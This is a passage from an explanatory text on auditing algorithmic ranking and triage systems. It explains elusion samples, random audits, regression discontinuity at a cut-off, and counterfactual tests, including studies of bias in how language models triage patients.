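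Retraining a model on an audit sample also makes that sample unreliable for testing the model. If the office retrains its model on the 28 missed reports it found, it needs a new sample to measure the new model, because the model will do better on those reports than on the ones nobody checked.

Grossman and Cormack doubt that lawyers should judge an individual review by its recall. They argue that researchers devised the measure to compare search methods under controlled conditions, and that people disagree about relevance. If one expert read an entire collection and a second expert graded the work, recall of about 65% would be a good result. An office has the same difficulty if two of its investigators would disagree about which reports needed action. But it still has to know roughly how many people it is missing, and Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that even a coarse estimate can expose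 a serious failure.

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, says that American federal courts have not ruled on these questions often or generally enough to give litigants a standard. In litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, for example, the court required the parties to disclose their recall but set no minimum. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, so they have an interest in the answer.

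An elusion test normally depends on the organisation under scrutiny, because that organisation holds the unselected material. Blind review and the duty to hand over the sample's contents make a bad result harder to hide. The office could give its auditors direct access to the closed reports.

Sampling gives people in danger a second chance to be found, but it also leads to visits to falsely accused people that would not otherwise have happened. Of the 100 sampled reports, 95 would turn out to need no action. Investigators could limit these visits by reading the file first, then calling the person who made the report, before deciding whether to visit.

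### Random selection regardless of score

Reading a sample afterwards works for documents because an email's relevance does not depend on whether anyone selected it. Rereading a rejected loan application, however, does not show whether the applicant would have repaid, which the lender can learn only by making the loan. Where an outcome can be seen only if the case is selected, an organisation has to select some cases at random and treat them like any other selected case.

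The US Internal Revenue Service uses scores to help choose which tax returns to audit, but its National Research Program also examines a random sample of returns. The agency uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update its scoring formulas. Random audits can uncover types of evasion that the scores don't detect, and taxpayers who have worked out how to get a low score still run some risk of an audit.

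For a random draw, the office would reserve perhaps 50 of its 500 places for reports below rank 450. If half of the reports ranked 451 to 500 need action, staff would normally find 25 in those places, while the random draw would find two or three. The office would miss about 22 people a year whom it could have helped, in return for evidence that could improve the model for everyone. One year's draw would give a very rough estimate, but the estimate would improve as results accumulated. Retraining on those results would also let the model learn about kinds of danger that it had ranked low.

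Only the deployer can select cases at random, although a regulator could require it to. The selection has to be truly random, because if a manager replaces sampled reports that look hopeless with more promising ones, the office will overestimate how many it missed.

Whether random selection is fair depends on what happens to the people selected. In the office or a medical care programme, they get help, and the people displaced by the lottery lose out. A tax audit is a burden, and honest taxpayers who are selected bear it to help produce a statistic. The IRS's earlier programme examined returns line by line, and the agency shelved a planned round in 1995 amid complaints about its cost and the burden on taxpayers.

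A random audit is defensible if everyone faces a known chance of being audited and the examination is no more intrusive than necessary. Detaining a random sample of defendants to test a risk score would be indefensible, but releasing a few whom the score marked as risky could be justified if, and only if, the danger to others were small.

### Comparing cases on either side of the cut-off

The office can estimate what it missed just below the cut-off from the reports it has already opened. The reports ranked 500 and 501, on either side of the cut-off, scored 0.412 and 0.411, so they were probably about equally likely to describe a real danger. If half of the reports ranked 451 to 500 needed action, slightly under half of those ranked 501 to 550 probably did too. A high share of reports needing action just above the cut-off is therefore a good argument for more staff.

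The office can also use the cut-off to estimate how being left out affects people, a method economists call *regression discontinuity*. People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, except that staff investigate only those above it. If those below it do much worse afterwards, the lack of an investigation is the likely reason.

Suppose the office obtains hospital records for the people in 500 reports over five years, 250 just above the cut-off and 250 just below. Within six months, 20 of the people above it (8%) and 45 of those below it (18%) went to hospital because of neglect or injury. Investigating 100 more reports just below the cut-off might therefore keep about ten people out of hospital, though allowing for chance, the true number could be from about four to 16. With only one year of records, the office might see four people out of 50 above the cut-off and nine out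 of 50 below it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Users of the cost-based health algorithm could do something similar at its 97th-percentile cut-off to learn whether the care programme helped patients at that point on the scale.

The method fails if something else changes at the cut-off or if people can push cases across it. Suppose call handlers learn that the word "bruise" raises a report's score and add it to the reports that worry them most. Cases just above the cut-off will then involve more danger than those just below it, so the comparison will make investigations look less useful than they are.

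The comparison also covers only cases near the cut-off, so it would provide no information about the elderly woman at rank 3,000. A system can rank borderline cases well while placing a whole group of serious ones much further down. Because the comparison measures harm only through recorded outcomes, a person who suffers neglect at home and never goes to hospital would count as safe.

An outside researcher or regulator could run this comparison using the logged scores and later records. The comparison is fair to the people it covers because it does not change anyone's treatment, but linking reports to hospital records requires a legal basis and good privacy protection. If the results show that people just below the cut-off come to harm, the office also has to decide what to do for those still waiting.

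### Changing one detail

To test whether a particular detail lowers a patient's rank, an auditor can change only that detail in a copy of the record. If the rank falls, the change caused the drop, unless randomness in the model did. Researchers often call this a *counterfactual audit*.

The largest recent example concerns emergency departments, where *triage* decides who sees a doctor first. Philip Jarrett, Andrew Jamieson and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas used records from two American hospitals to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, though only one in each pair later deteriorated. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers asked three open-source language models which patient was more likely to get worse and should have priority. All three models did well above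 chance when the clinical records were neutral.

The researchers then added 18 kinds of detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate, making 221,556 comparisons in total (Alexander, 2026, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful changes in every model and both sets of records, switching the model's choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

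The stigmatising wording of a detail also did more damage than the alternative in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. For example, "17 visits in the past 12 months" did more damage than "established patient with multiple chronic conditions". However, this comparison does not isolate tone, because the paired phrases differ in content. Another pair contrasted "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which are different medical situations that a doctor could reasonably respond to differently.

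A strength of the study is that the researchers knew which patient had actually deteriorated, so they could tell when a model switched from the right choice to the wrong one. But that outcome was for the patient as originally described. If frequent visitors really were less likely to deteriorate than other patients who seemed equally ill, giving some weight to frequent visits could improve a model's choices overall, even though it made these particular choices worse. To find out, a hospital would have to check how its own frequent visitors fare.

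The models also compared two patients at a time instead of ranking a full waiting room, and nobody used their answers to treat patients. A change that reverses a choice between two patients might move someone by one place or by twenty in a real queue. The results varied so much between models that the researchers recommend testing each tool against the outcomes of past patients before a hospital uses it.

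A detail that seems harmless in one test can strongly affect the results of another. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three commercial models the same description of headaches, blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the patient's age and sex, and repeated each version 30 times per model.

| Model | Young women sent to emergency care | Young men sent to emergency care |
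|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.7% | 66.7% |

The gap disappeared for patients aged 65. The models tended to diagnose young women with a pressure disorder more common in women of childbearing age, and recommended an ordinary appointment. For men, they kept a brain tumour or similar growth among the possible diagnoses. Diagnosing the pressure disorder may be statistically reasonable, but a young woman with a tumour would wait longer because of that diagnosis. Wong argues that triage systems should judge urgency separately from the likeliest diagnosis. The study used one set of symptoms and no real patients, so it cannot show how often this would cause harm.

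An auditor looking for omissions needs to record the direction of each change. A model that raises the urgency of half the patients and lowers it for the other half may show no average effect while delaying many of them. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tests ten models on children's emergency care and therefore counts shifts towards lower and higher urgency separately. It also reports changes of more than one level on the five-level scale that many hospitals use.

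Single-detail tests need few resources, and anyone who can submit cases to a model can run them. The developer and the deployer can do so before the system affects anyone, and outsiders can test an open-source model without permission. Auditors work on copies of patient records, so the tests don't make any patient wait longer, but the auditors still need to protect the records. Sending invented job applications to a real employer is harder to justify, because they take up a recruiter's time and may push real applicants down the list.

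The office could try this on the neighbour's report by adding a sentence about bruises. If the report rose from rank 3,000 into the top 500, the manager would have good evidence that the model ranks dangers higher when they leave visible marks. But someone has to suspect that a detail affects the ranking before they can test it, and the test cannot be used to count how many people the model has missed.

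An audit that changes only a person's recorded group and compares the scores can also miss that a system treats that group badly. The cost-based health algorithm put Black patients at a disadvantage without using race, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed any score.
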